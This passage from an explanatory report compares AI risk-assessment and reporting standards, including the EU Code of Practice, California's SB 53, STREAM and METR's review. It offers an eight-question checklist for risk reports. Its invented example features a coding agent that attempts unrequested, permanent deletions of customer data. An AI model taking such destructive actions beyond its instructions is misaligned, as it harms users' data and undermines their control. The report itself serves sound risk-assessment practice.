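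STREAM grades the reporting of tests, not the tests themselves or the safety of the model. A developer could get full marks for its report on badly flawed tests if it disclosed enough for readers to see the flaws. The first version does not cover trials with human participants or red-team exercises.

### Legal duties in late 2026

The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. These duties have applied since August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, including by demanding information or recalling a model. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A company that has not signed the Code of Practice must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

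California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outsiders took part. The law doesn't require them to combine the results into an overall verdict or commission an outside audit, but it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

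California's SB 53 goes further than the Code on the internal use of models. Under the Code, a company must produce a Model Report before it puts a model on the market, so a model that it uses only internally may not need one. SB 53 requires large developers to regularly send a state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. When METR revised its template for company policies, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), to cover SB 53, it added a section on internal-use risk reports.

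New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's approach of requiring disclosure, but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

The table compares the Code and SB 53 with the two standards that do not bind AI developers.

| Document | Overall judgement | Role of outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Required: whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable | Must test the model, with exceptions |
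| California's SB 53 | Not required: summaries of assessments and their results are enough | Optional, but the developer must disclose their role |
| Directive 203 | Required: one main message drawn from all the judgements | None required |
| STREAM | Required for chemical and biological risk | Vouch for details too sensitive to publish |

Outside testers under the Code gather facts about the model, but neither the Code nor SB 53 requires an outsider to review the whole argument, as METR did for Anthropic.

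### Eight tests

The following list combines the most useful requirements. Authors can use it to check a draft, and readers can use it to decide how much to trust a finished report.

1. Is the question precise? Under ODNI's directive, analysts should address the likelihood, timing and nature of an event.
2. Is there a date after which new evidence does not count? The directive lists the age of information among the things that affect its quality, and Anthropic's policy requires a coverage date.
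3. Does the author name the load-bearing evidence? For full marks under STREAM, a developer must explain how much each test contributed to its conclusion.
4. Does the author show contrary evidence and defeaters? The directive requires analysts to acknowledge significant information against their judgements.
5. Does the author consider whether safeguards, or pieces of evidence, could fail together? None of the three standards deals with this directly. The test comes from the Lewis group's criticism of the Reactor Safety Study.
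6. Does the author express uncertainty in defined terms? The directive's scale is one way to do this, and a numerical range is another.
7. Does the author record dissent? This is one of STREAM's criteria for interpreting results.
8. Does the author state what would change the verdict? The Commission's chapter requires this in every Model Report.

METR's separate grades for evidence, reasoning and agreement would complement this list, because an assessment can pass all eight tests and still reach a conclusion that a reviewer rejects.

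### A constructed example

The following assessment is invented. A company is about to sell a coding agent to 400 business customers, and writes:

> We have thoroughly assessed our new coding agent and consider the risk to customers' data to be low. The agent performed well in a large trial. Nearly all customers require a person to approve deletions, and nearly all keep backups. Our experts support this conclusion, and we will continue to monitor the situation.

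It is unclear what counts as harm, over what period, or which version of the agent the company tested. "Low" has no definition, and the paragraph contains no contrary evidence. The company mentions two protections without considering whether the same customers lack both. It also promises to monitor the situation without stating what would change its mind. A repaired version might read:

> We think it is unlikely (20–45%) that version 2.1 of our agent will permanently destroy a customer's data, without anyone asking it to, between 1 December 2026 and 31 May 2027. Our best estimate is 26%, based on evidence up to 15 November 2026. Our confidence is low because the estimate depends mainly on three attempts by the agent, in 60,000 trial sessions, to delete data that nobody had asked it to delete. With so few attempts, the true chance of a permanent loss could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to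 58%. At the trial rate, we expect about 120 attempts in the 2.4 million sessions planned for these six months. Eight customers have turned off the approval step and four keep no backups. One customer has done both and accounts for nearly all the risk. We assume that each protection works wherever a customer uses it, but in a drill, one user in 50 approved a harmful deletion without reading the request. Allowing for this would raise our estimate to 27%. One of our four assessors would put the chance above 45%, because the customers in the trial were unusually careful. We will revise the estimate if attempts exceed one in 10,000 sessions, if another customer drops both protections, or if we change the model.

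The 26% is the chance of at least one attempt on the one unprotected customer. If 120 attempts are spread evenly over 400 customers, each customer can expect 0.3 attempts, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26%. Someone who knew only that 2% of customers had no approval step and 1% had no backups might have treated the two as independent and calculated 120 × 0.02 × 0.01, or 0.024 expected losses, which gives about a 2% chance of a loss. The word "low" in the first version could have meant either figure.

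The repaired version also shows that the company could remove most of the risk by persuading one customer to turn on the approval step.

An assessor of catastrophic risk could still answer all eight questions, but would rarely have events to count, so the range would be much wider. Good answers do not guarantee a good verdict, though. The list does not specify which systems to examine, so it might not have led Anthropic to its contractors' platforms in February.

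### What assessments cost

A full risk report takes much more work than the eight tests. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 but did not publish its pilot report until late October, after releasing newer models. Bowman thought later reports should be much faster because they could build on the first. Part of the delay came from setting up the outside review, because Anthropic and METR needed several attempts to work out what METR should ask for and how to share it.

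Some of that effort also improved safety. The team found the neglected security detail, and it learned that a method for studying the model's internal workings, which Anthropic had not been prioritising, could have made part of its argument much stronger. Bowman thinks this benefit alone is reason enough for other developers to write such reports.

The regulator also needs enough staff to read the reports. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would face these duties. But the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, and the experts cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass that threshold within a few years. Unless the Commission raises it, its staff could spend much of their time on models that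 are no longer near the frontier.

A slow assessment can be out of date by the time it appears. If AI progress ran at double its normal pace, effective computing power would grow about ninefold in six months, so an assessment that took six months might describe a model far weaker than the developer's latest.

The Code deals with this partly through updates. A company must revise its Model Report when a serious incident, a new tool or a better test undermines the justification. For its most capable models, it must do so at least every six months, with some exceptions. It can reuse parts of an earlier assessment that still apply, but must keep a dated log of what it changed and why. Updating is much less work than starting again, but people who update an old argument may be slow to notice that it no longer holds.

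### Compliance without thought

A standard form makes reports easier to compare, but also easier to write without thinking. METR's template contains ready-made wording and places for a company to add its own justifications. METR designed it to meet or exceed the requirements of the Code and SB 53, but does not believe that it "reduces risks to acceptable levels", so a company could adopt nearly all of the wording and still have an inadequate policy.

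McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent superficial compliance by asking specific questions. A developer could answer "How did you develop the test?" vaguely, so they ask about the question-writers' experience and whether anyone independently reviewed the answers. But their scoring system gives a developer one point for reporting the number of questions and one point for stating what would have falsified its conclusion, so a developer that wanted a high score would start with the items that are easiest to report.

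Detailed criteria don't remove the need for judgement. When Reed and colleagues applied STREAM, two of the three researchers independently assessed the reporting of most tests. All three then discussed any disagreements, and they had to settle a few by majority vote.
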